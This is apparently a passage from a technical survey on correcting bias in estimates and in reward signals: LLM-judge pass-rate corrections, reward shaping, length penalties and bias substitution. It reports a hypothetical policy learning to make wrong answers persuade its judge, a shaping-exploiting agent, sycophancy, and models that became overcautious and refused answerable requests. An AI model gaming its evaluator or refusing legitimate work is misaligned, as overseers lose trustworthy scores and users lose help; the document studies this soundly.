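Part of their case is that an estimate and its standard error are linked. In any finite sample, even a valid instrument has some chance covariance with the hidden influences $u$. This covariance enters the numerator of the estimate and, because $u$ is also related to the cause, the denominator too. When the instrument and $u$ are both positively related to the cause, a sample with a large positive chance covariance produces an estimate that is too high and makes the instrument look strong, which makes the standard error too small. The estimates closest to the plain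 regression's biased estimate therefore look the most precise.

Keane and Neal simulated an instrument just strong enough to justify the old threshold, with moderate confounding that pushed the plain regression's estimate upwards. The usual test detected a true effect of +0.3 in 13% of simulations but an effect of −0.3 in only 0.2%, so an economist checking whether a programme does harm would almost never detect it. Keane and Neal recommend the Anderson–Rubin test, which with one instrument checks whether the instrument predicts the outcome. This involves no division, so a weak instrument can't distort it.

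Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, defend the usual method for studies with a single instrument. As the instrument gets weaker, the bias grows, but so does the standard error, and the confidence interval widens to match. They measure the severity of the confounding, which they call endogeneity, as the correlation between the hidden influences on the outcome and those on the cause. As long as this correlation is below about 0.76, a 95% interval contains the true effect at least 90% of the time, however weak the instrument is. In three well-known studies, including the one on birthdays, the estimated endogeneity never exceeded 0.47. The true return to schooling would have to be about triple the plain estimate for endogeneity to reach 0.76.

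They also warn against keeping only studies whose $F$ passes a threshold. A weak instrument passes mostly in samples where chance makes it look strong, and these samples also have the largest chance covariance between the instrument and the hidden influences, so discarding the rest makes the bias worse. Checking only that the instrument moves the cause in the expected direction roughly halves the typical bias and barely reduces coverage.

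The two sides disagree mainly about what a correction has to achieve. Angrist and Kolesár accept that false findings tend to fall in the direction of the plain regression's bias, but they judge a method by how often its intervals contain the truth. Intervals can meet that standard and still be too wide to show whether the corrected estimate beats the plain one. If a developer estimates a bias in order to subtract it from a reward, training uses only the estimate, not the interval, so Keane and Neal's criterion is the relevant one. Both papers assume a valid instrument, and Angrist and Kolesár explicitly set aside the influential observations that Young found to be common.

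### Correcting an AI judge's pass rate

The same kind of division appears when developers use a language model to estimate how often another model is right. The judge's pass rate $s$ is the share of answers it accepts. As with any verifier, $s=\rho^++Jp$, where $p$ is the true share of correct answers, $\rho^+$ is the judge's false-positive rate and $J$ is the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers. Solving for $p$ gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for screening tests in medicine:

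$$\hat p=\frac{s-\rho^+}{J}$$

Developers estimate $\rho^+$ and $J$ from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have marked by hand. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 60% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. The raw pass rate is 0.55. With the right acceptance rates, the formula gives the true share of correct answers, $(0.55-0.50)/0.10=0.50$. If the developers instead estimate the acceptance rate for incorrect answers as 0.47, the formula gives $0.08/0.13=0.615$, an error of 0.115, compared with 0.05 for the raw pass rate.

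A three-point error is easy to make, since it is one standard error for a calibration set with about 280 incorrect answers. An error in the other direction is even worse, because a rate of 0.53 shrinks the denominator and gives a corrected score of 0.29. To improve on the raw score here, developers must know the rate to within about one point, which is still only one standard error with 2,500 incorrect answers.

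| True rate | Judge accepts (correct / incorrect) | J | Raw score | Corrected score, with the second rate misjudged by −0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.615 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.521 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.385 |

In the second row, a better judge produces the same raw score, and the same misjudgement now leaves the corrected score closer to the truth. The third row uses the weak judge again, but with a much worse model. The raw score barely changes, because a weak judge passes about half of the answers whatever their quality. Here even a badly calibrated correction is more accurate than the raw score. The raw score in the first row was nearly right only because the true rate happened to be close to one half.

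*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, calibrated it on a tenth of the human votes and estimated the win rates of six models. Across 100 random splits of the data, the correction reduced the average bias for all six. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

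For a judge that is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, Lee and colleagues prove that the correction has less bias than the raw score once the calibration set is large enough. The required size is on the order of $2q/(2q-1)^2$, where $q$ is the judge's accuracy, or about 3 answers at 90% accuracy, 110 at 55% and 2,550 at 51%. This condition covers only bias, and keeping the variance small is more demanding. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected score to have a lower variance than the average of the human labels in the calibration set. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

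When $J$ is large, the formula is fairly safe. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether items from different reviewers were similar. It recognised 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones, so $J$ was 0.84 and the division magnified any error by a factor of only 1.2. *Catching One in Five* (2026), by contrast, describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which the judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. With a flag rate of zero, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates, so correction cannot recover the missed defects.

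### When the error rates belong to another model

Calibration takes human labour, so developers may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. The formula still works with reused rates if the judge's acceptance rates depend only on whether an answer is correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final choice. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models, as a company might when it compares a new model with one it already uses.

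These are the results for biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's accuracy | Gemma's lead over Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.766 | +0.048 |
| Raw pass rate | 0.699 | −0.127 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | 0.244 | −0.330 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 0.575 | −0.002 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | 0.807 | +0.149 |

The raw score put the wrong model ahead, and the correction more than doubled its lead. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −0.493 to −0.194, so the result also looked certain. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The correction treated the judge's harshness toward Gemma as lower accuracy, and dividing by a $J$ of 0.38 enlarged the error. Fiedler derives a formula for this bias, which, with the measured rates, accounts for about 0.46 of the 0.52 error in Gemma's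 estimated accuracy.

Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes this mismatch, but the denominator is still small. The judge's $J$ on Gemma's answers was only 0.09, and the interval for Gemma's corrected accuracy ran from 0 to 1.

The correction did help on law questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 0.334 and the raw score was 0.723. Correcting with Qwen's rates gave 0.351. That estimate was close partly by luck, since its interval ran from 0 to 0.65 and correcting with Gemma's own rates gave 0.019. But the raw score was so far off that almost any correction would have improved it.

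PPI++, in the last row of the table, avoids the division. It starts from the share of correct answers in a calibration set drawn from the model under test. It then adds a weight times the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new answers and on the calibration set. The Rogan–Gladen formula has the same form with a weight of $1/J$, which grows without limit as $J$ approaches zero. The PPI++ weight is the one that minimises the variance, and it shrinks to zero along with $J$. A useless judge therefore has no influence, and the estimate uses only the human labels. The small weight limits the harm from a noisy correction for the same reason as in the earlier example of the noisy penalty.

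PPI++ needs human labels for every model, and it was not fully reliable either. In biology, it picked the right model but overstated that model's lead threefold. Methods of this family also become biased when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the new answers, as Lee and colleagues show. The Rogan–Gladen correction tolerates that change as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Which method is safer depends on whether the model's accuracy or the judge's error rates are more likely to change.

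### Where the analogy with training stops

In all these cases, the estimate's errors may be large, but using the estimate doesn't change them. Running a regression doesn't alter men's birthdays. If a developer corrects a judge's pass rate on a fixed set of answers, the judge's error rates on those answers stay the same.

A policy in training can learn to trigger the judge's errors. Suppose developers have perfectly measured how often the weak judge accepts the starting model's answers, and it accepts 60% of the correct ones and 50% of the incorrect ones. They then train the model on the judge's verdicts. The model's accuracy stays at 50%, but its incorrect answers become more persuasive, and the judge now accepts 58% of them.

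The raw pass rate rises from 0.55 to 0.59, and the corrected score, still using the original error rates, rises from 0.50 to $(0.59-0.50)/0.10=0.90$. The correction was exact on the audit distribution, but it now gives 90% accuracy for a model that has learned only how to pass. Fiedler's judge also had different error rates for different models, but neither model had trained against it. Training pushes the error rates in the direction that raises scores, so the error measured beforehand doesn't limit the error afterwards. Developers who build such a correction into the reward, as some methods for noisy verifiers do, have to re-estimate the rates as the policy changes.

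## Reward shaping and length penalties that overcorrect

An extra reward can change what a system learns even when nobody is trying to correct a bias. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a distant goal. An agent that starts with random movements almost never reaches such a goal, so they added a small reward whenever the bicycle moved closer to it, but subtracted nothing when it moved away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point, collecting the reward on every lap.

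Reward shaping gives an agent intermediate rewards, such as one point for every metre it rides a bicycle towards a goal. An agent that rides laps, each taking it 20 metres closer to the goal and then 20 metres back, earns 20 points per lap and can repeat this without limit. If it also lost a point for every metre it rode away from the goal, each lap would earn nothing.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this repair into a theorem in 1999. Let $\Phi(s)$, the potential, be any function that gives a number to each state $s$, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, the designer adds

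$$\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. Over a whole run the terms cancel in pairs, because the potential of each state enters with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. If the potential is zero at the end of the run, the discounted total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't influence that total, so the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: for any shaping reward that doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it changes the best policy.

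### Why every length penalty falls outside the theorem

When a language model answers a single prompt, the prompt is the starting state and the finished answer ends the run. The shaping terms then add up to $-\Phi(x)$, so potential-based shaping shifts the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt, as Lamparth and colleagues point out. This shift doesn't affect which answers training favours.

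Potential-based shaping still leaves an answer's total reward unchanged if we treat each token as a separate step. Suppose the potential falls by 0.01 with every token, so the answer loses 0.01 points per token. When a 200-token answer ends, the potential returns to zero and the answer regains the 2 points it lost. A length penalty deducts the same points per token but doesn't return them when the answer ends.

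A useful length penalty has to lie outside the safe class. Under the theorem, changes within that class preserve the policy that is best under the original reward, but if that reward gives too much credit for length, developers want to change that policy. They therefore have no general guarantee, and the result depends on the penalty's size and what it removes.

### How strong a penalty should be

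Suppose true quality rises by 0.2 points per unit of length, while the reward model adds 0.5 points per unit, a bias of 0.3. A penalty of $\lambda$ per unit leaves a slope of $0.5-\lambda$, so a penalty of 0.3 gives the correct slope. A penalty above 0.6, twice the bias, leaves a larger slope error than no penalty.

Developers rarely know the true slope, and many instead aim for a reward uncorrelated with length. In this example, that requires a penalty of 0.5, which overshoots by 0.2 but still reduces the error. If the true slope had been 0.3, the same penalty would have changed the error from +0.2 to −0.3. Removing all dependence on length makes the slope error larger whenever more than half of that dependence was justified.

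The effect on the trained policy also depends on the amount of optimisation. Suppose answers differ in content as well as length, and each unit of content adds one point to both the true reward and the proxy. In the starting model's answers, content and length are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Training raises average content by $1/\beta$ and average length by $(0.5-\lambda)/\beta$. The table shows the gain in true reward, first with $\beta$ held at 1 and then with $\beta$ adjusted so that every policy has the same KL divergence from the starting model.

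| Penalty | Slope error | Gain in true reward, same $\beta$ | Gain in true reward, same KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

With $\beta$ fixed, even the exact penalty looks harmful, because longer answers are better in this example and the penalty weakens the total push towards better answers. At equal KL divergence, the exact penalty gives the best result, and the penalty becomes harmful at about 0.57, close to twice the bias. Comparing a penalty with no correction requires equal optimisation, so the last column is the fairer comparison.

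### Length that carried information

Lamparth and colleagues propose a test for whether overcorrection comes from excessive strength or lost information. Developers scale the correction by several fractions between 0 and 1, keeping $\beta$ fixed, and measure the true reward of each resulting policy. If any fraction gives a higher true reward than no correction, the cause is excessive strength, and otherwise it is lost information.

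The table above shows a weakness in this test. With $\beta$ fixed, no fraction of the penalty helps, so developers would attribute the failure to lost information and abandon a penalty that works at equal KL divergence. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores before and after a correction, and describe a variant that restores the original spread. Repeating the test at equal KL divergence would also separate the two explanations.

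Sometimes no strength works even then. Suppose a unit of length can be either useful detail, worth 0.8 points, or padding, worth nothing, and the reward model adds 0.4 for both. If the two are equally common, the reward model is right about length on average. A penalty of $\lambda$ per unit leaves an error of $-(0.4+\lambda)$ on detail and $0.4-\lambda$ on padding. The squared errors add up to

$$0.32+2\lambda^2$$

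so any penalty makes the total worse. Only a correction that can tell padding from detail would help.

A simulation by Lamparth and colleagues shows that a penalty can do this kind of harm even if the feature it targets has no effect on true reward. The targeted feature, a stand-in for length, had a correlation of 0.5 with real quality in the starting model's answers. Removing it from the reward lowered true reward by 0.156. When the correlation was −0.5, the same correction raised true reward by 0.156. Training makes some of the starting model's existing answers more likely and others less, so training towards shorter answers also favours whatever tends to accompany them. In this simulation the change is proportional to the strength of the correction, so when the correlation is positive, a weaker penalty does less harm but still lowers true reward.

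A similar loss occurs with real preference data. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment on two common ways to remove the influence of length on a reward model, one of which balanced the training data by length. Both methods made the model less accurate at predicting human preferences, and each more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

### Reward models that already penalise length

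Some reward models have a built-in overcorrection. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then rewrote the correct answer more verbosely (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the original and verbose versions of the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often.

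| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance on answers of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers rather than correct ones. The four newer models have the opposite bias. The AllenAI model scored the incorrect answer higher in 44% of cases when the correct answer was verbose, compared with 19% when it was concise.

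Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the newer models' training data, which their developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't compare the same model trained with and without the curation, and the rewriting may have changed more than length. On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark, the same four models still gave higher scores to longer answers, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. A reward model can therefore score longer answers higher across a mixture of prompts, yet lower the score of a correct solution when someone pads it out.

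The repair in the last column, a linear probe, works inside the reward model. Just before it produces a score, the model represents the answer as a vector $h$. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors over verbose answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as the direction $p$ that represents length. After scaling $p$ to length 1, they replaced $h$ with

$$h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

which removes the part of the vector that lies along $p$. Developers don't have to choose the sign of the correction, so the same method lowers the scores of long answers in DeBERTa and raises them in the newer models. It significantly improved accuracy on verbose answers in three of the four newer models, and their accuracy on concise answers changed by less than a point.

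### Two debiasing methods under selection

Lamparth and colleagues then compared this probe with a published alternative, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which fits a smooth curve of score against length over many answers and subtracts it from the scores. Lamparth and Fein both helped develop the probe, so the comparison isn't independent. For each prompt, each of the same five reward models picked the best of 64 answers from a small language model. The prompts were 512 general instructions from the AlpacaEval benchmark and 807 mathematics questions from GSM8K.

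When the researchers pooled the answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration looked almost perfect. The average absolute correlation between score and length across the five models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and the results within prompts were quite different.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, calibration | AlpacaEval, probe | GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected | GSM8K accuracy, calibration | GSM8K accuracy, probe |
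|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

(The AlpacaEval columns give the average correlation between score and length within a prompt.)

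After calibration, all four newer models scored longer answers lower within a prompt. The AllenAI model already did so, and its negative correlation between length and score became stronger. For the three Skywork models, the correlation changed from positive to negative. In three of the four models, the correlation was stronger than before calibration.

A length penalty can overcorrect when it is estimated from scores pooled across prompts. Suppose average scores rise by 0.5 per unit of average length across prompts, because some prompts call for long answers and receive good ones, but scores rise by only 0.1 per unit among answers to the same prompt. If length varies as much between prompts as within them, the pooled slope is 0.3. Subtracting it removes the pooled correlation but changes the slope within each prompt from 0.1 to −0.2. The correction is too large because much of it reflects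 differences between prompts, which never affect the choice of answer.

On GSM8K the calibration erred in the opposite direction, leaving all five models favouring longer answers to the same question. This is probably because harder questions lead to both longer answers and lower scores, which makes the pooled slope negative, so subtracting it adds a bonus for length.

Calibration had mixed effects on answer quality. With the AllenAI model, it lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 3.6 points, or about 29 questions out of 807. Skywork-Qwen-8B acquired almost as large a length bonus on GSM8K but lost only 0.6 points, so the size of the remaining bias doesn't predict the drop in accuracy. On AlpacaEval, a judge compared the answers selected with and without calibration, and the results were adjusted for length. The calibrated selections did slightly worse for two reward models, slightly better for two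 and about the same for one, always within two points of an even split.

The probe did better overall and won the AlpacaEval comparison for four of the five reward models. But with the AllenAI model, its selections won only 46.2% of the time, the worst result for either method, even though the probe brought the correlation with length close to zero. Lamparth and colleagues ran both methods at a single strength, so their results don't show whether a weaker version would have avoided the losses.

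### Length penalties in reasoning training

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before they answer, often for thousands of tokens. A verifier usually supplies the main reward, and developers add a length penalty to save computing time. The common training methods sample a group of answers to the same problem and give each one an advantage,

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

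where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can cancel the strength of a length penalty. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong, with lengths of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. Without a penalty, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per thousand tokens, their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 for any positive $\lambda$. Even a tiny penalty therefore trains the model to stop sooner on problems it never solves.

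In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) derive the general formula behind this effect. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward hurt task performance at every penalty strength they tried.

An obvious remedy is to reward brevity only in correct answers. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They also cut some of its reasoning short and made it answer at once, so that training included short examples. The shortest correct answer in a group earned a total reward of 2.19, the longest correct answer 1.05 and a wrong answer at most 0.1. If wrong answers also qualify for the length reward, a short one can earn 1.29, more than a long correct one. Han and colleagues tried both versions and tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks.

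| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9% | 4,765 |
| No length reward | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Length reward for correct answers only | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Length reward for all answers | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Compared with using no length reward, rewarding brevity in wrong answers lowered accuracy by 2.2 points and even made answers longer. Han and colleagues explain that the reward for short wrong answers weakened the pressure to shorten correct ones. That explanation may be incomplete, because they got almost the same result (60.3% accuracy at 4,482 tokens) when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers but raised the reward's weight from 1 to 1.5, with a similar weight on accuracy.

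Restricting the penalty to correct answers isn't always enough either. Li and colleagues tested an earlier method of this kind at two strengths. On MATH500, a fairly easy benchmark, accuracy fell from 87.2% with no length control to 76.0% at one strength and 60.5% at the other. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult competition, it stayed at about 41%. A likely cause is the same division by the standard deviation. On easy problems, every answer in the group is often correct, so the rewards differ only because of length and the penalty again acts at full strength.

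A fixed length limit produced the opposite pattern. When Li and colleagues penalised answers longer than 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on MATH500 but from 41.0% to 32.5% on AIME, because the harder problems needed longer reasoning.

Li and colleagues' own method multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it. An answer of length $\ell$, in a group with average length $\bar\ell$, receives

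$$R\times\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

A wrong answer with a reward of zero still gets zero, however short it is. They chose $\alpha=0.33$ after looking for the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost never receive a negative advantage. At that value, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. They compare each answer's length with the group average, so answers to hard problems can be longer. They also drop groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward, since only length would separate those answers.

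The next table compares both methods with ordinary training that has no length control.

| Study, model and test | No length control | With length control |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 1.5B, five maths benchmarks | 61.1% at 3,822 tokens | 63.3% at 2,710 tokens |
| Han and colleagues, 7B, five maths benchmarks | 76.0% at 3,405 tokens | 75.2% at 2,999 tokens |
| Li and colleagues, 7B, AIME 2024 | 57.1% at 11,079 tokens | 60.1% at 7,923 tokens |
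| Li and colleagues, 7B, MATH500 | 92.1% at 5,006 tokens | 94.0% at 1,764 tokens |
| Li and colleagues, 7B, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 42.4 at 10,956 tokens | 41.6 at 7,504 tokens |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard (chat) | 90.6 at 2,343 tokens | 92.8 at 1,178 tokens |

Answers became shorter in every row, and both drops in score were 0.8 points. Han and colleagues present their 7B result as a gain because the model scored 74.5% before training, but the same training without length control reached 76.0%. Many developers would accept that difference for 12% fewer tokens.

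Length control can also prevent training from making a model worse. On AlpacaEval, the smaller Qwen3-4B model scored 40.1 before training, 33.9 after training without length control and 44.1 after training with it. Li and colleagues used the same Skywork reward model in these chat experiments as in the trivia experiment, where a length penalty made a model overconfident. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure which answer a judge prefers, so a high score doesn't rule out overconfidence here.

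## Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

A length penalty can make a model overconfident even though the penalty doesn't reward confidence. Reward models usually have several biases, and the features they reward are correlated in real answers. When developers remove one bias, training can push the model further towards another, an effect called bias substitution.

### How one bias gives way to another

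Confident answers, like long ones, are somewhat more likely to be good, so reward models learn to favour them too. Studies collected by Lamparth and colleagues show that reward models give an otherwise identical answer a higher score when it states higher confidence. Some reward models score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

The features are also related. Language models tend to write more when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications and alternatives. A hedged answer therefore gains points for length but loses them for lack of confidence.

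If developers remove the reward for length, hedging loses as many points as before for sounding less confident, but no longer gains any for making the answer longer. Training then favours answers without qualifications, whether or not the model has good grounds to be sure.

A single reward model can have many biases for training to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model in the trivia experiment. They found that 10 of 17 suspect features raised the reward model's scores but made answers worse according to a stronger language model. These features included triple spaces between words and invented supporting details.

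### A worked example with two biases

Suppose the starting model's answers vary in length and in stated confidence. Both are normally distributed, measured from their averages and scaled to variance 1, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The reward is $c^\top y$, where $y$ lists an answer's two features and $c$ lists their weights. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{c^\top y/\beta}$, so its density is proportional to

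$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,y^\top\Sigma^{-1}y+\tfrac1\beta\,c^\top y\Big)$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution, with the same covariance and a mean of

$$\frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}$$

Each feature shifts in proportion to its own weight plus the other feature's weight times the correlation between them. Suppose $\beta=1$, the correlation is −0.5, and the reward gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5. Confidence then shifts by $0.5-0.5\times1=0$. If developers remove the length weight, confidence shifts by 0.5, even though its own weight hasn't changed.

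| Bias removed | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Length | −0.25 | +0.5 | 0.125 |
| Confidence | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before any correction, the two biases partly cancel each other out, as the opposing errors do in the Indian village data. Without the length weight, answers become shorter than the starting model's, because confident answers tend to be short.

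The comparison at fixed $\beta$ understates the problem. The corrected policy's KL divergence from the starting model, which here equals $c^\top\Sigma c/2\beta^2$, is only a third of the uncorrected policy's. If developers lowered $\beta$ for the corrected policy until the two divergences were equal, confidence would shift by 0.87.

Whether removing the length bias strengthens or weakens a second bias depends on the sign of the correlation between the two features. At +0.5, confidence shifts by 1 before the correction and by 0.5 after it, so the correction reduces both biases. Removing a weight $a$ from length changes the average of any other feature by $-a\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length. A second bias therefore grows only if the feature it favours is more common in short answers. Lamparth and colleagues formally define substitution more broadly, to include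 any shift in another spurious feature, even a fall. In their simulated examples of harmful substitution, the second feature falls.

Accuracy follows the same formula. As in the earlier simulation, removing the length weight lowers accuracy if accurate answers tend to be longer and raises it if they tend to be shorter. Confidence rises by 0.5 in both cases, so a new bias doesn't prove that the correction did harm. In this model, the rise in confidence and any loss of accuracy are separate effects of no longer rewarding length.

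Real reward models are not linear. Lamparth and colleagues also worked out a case in which the reward includes squared length. The extra term enlarges the shifts but doesn't change their direction if developers estimate the length weight from answers like the starting model's.

### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues used the trivia experiment to test for substitution in a real training run. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained it further with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. They used four answers per prompt, each at most 256 tokens long. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general requests.

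The penalty deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens. The researchers trained four models at each strength, using different random seeds and 600 steps per run. They then asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each answer was correct. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and checked how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it.

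| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
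| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% (59–62) | 61% (59–63) | 62% (60–63) |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% (52–64) | 65% (59–70) | 60% (54–66) |

(Brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence carries no information.)

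Training without a penalty didn't change TriviaQA accuracy or confidence, so the harm came from the penalty. The harm didn't extend to MMLU, where the model only has to pick a letter. Developers who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the penalty shortened answers without doing harm.

The model's overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for only 4. Rescaling the model's stated probabilities could narrow the gap, but it wouldn't restore the lost accuracy or make confidence a better guide to which answers are right.

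Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. The weaker penalty, 4, brought them back to roughly their original length, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were of borderline statistical significance. The clear damage appeared at the stronger penalty, 8, which made answers 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. That penalty may have been too strong, although the weaker one showed no gain in accuracy either.

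Lamparth and colleagues treat confidence as irrelevant to factual accuracy when they classify the result as bias substitution. They infer the cause from what reward models are known to score highly, and did not test whether the trained policy's rewards had come to depend more on confidence. As in the worked example, the penalty could have lowered accuracy and raised confidence separately. They also did not count refusals, which would lower accuracy on TriviaQA too.

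The experiment covers one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts. The interval for accuracy at the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone graded the TriviaQA answers, so the accuracy, calibration error and AUROC figures all depend on its grading. The runs used the same $\beta$ but did not end at the same KL divergence.

### Length and sycophancy

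Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is another bias that a length penalty might strengthen. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault, so an answer that endorsed the poster's behaviour was probably sycophantic. A language model had labelled 39% of the answers as endorsements.

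Endorsements were 124.5 characters shorter than other answers (95% interval 109 to 140) after adjustment for differences between models and posts. This is likely because disagreeing takes more explanation than agreeing. When researchers asked the models separately for a one-word verdict, sycophantic verdicts were not reliably linked to the length of the full answer.

If a reward model favours both length and agreement, the formula from the worked example predicts that removing the length reward makes answers more sycophantic. In the GRPO runs, however, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under questioning did not change significantly. The starting model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which left less room for an increase. Abandoning a correct answer is also a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct.

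The Reddit data are weak evidence for the prediction because they contain only one answer per model for each post, whereas training compares answers to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment that suggests the opposite, in which a policy trained to exploit either a reward model's length bias or its sycophancy became worse on both. If the two rise together, a length penalty should reduce sycophancy.

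### Other cases in language models

A study by Miao and colleagues (2025), which Lamparth and colleagues discuss, tried the same kind of length penalty on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. Answer quality, as judged by GPT-4, still declined late in training. The remaining fault was that the models were too cautious and refused requests they should have answered. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. The study therefore shows that a length penalty can leave another fault in place, but not that the penalty made that fault worse.

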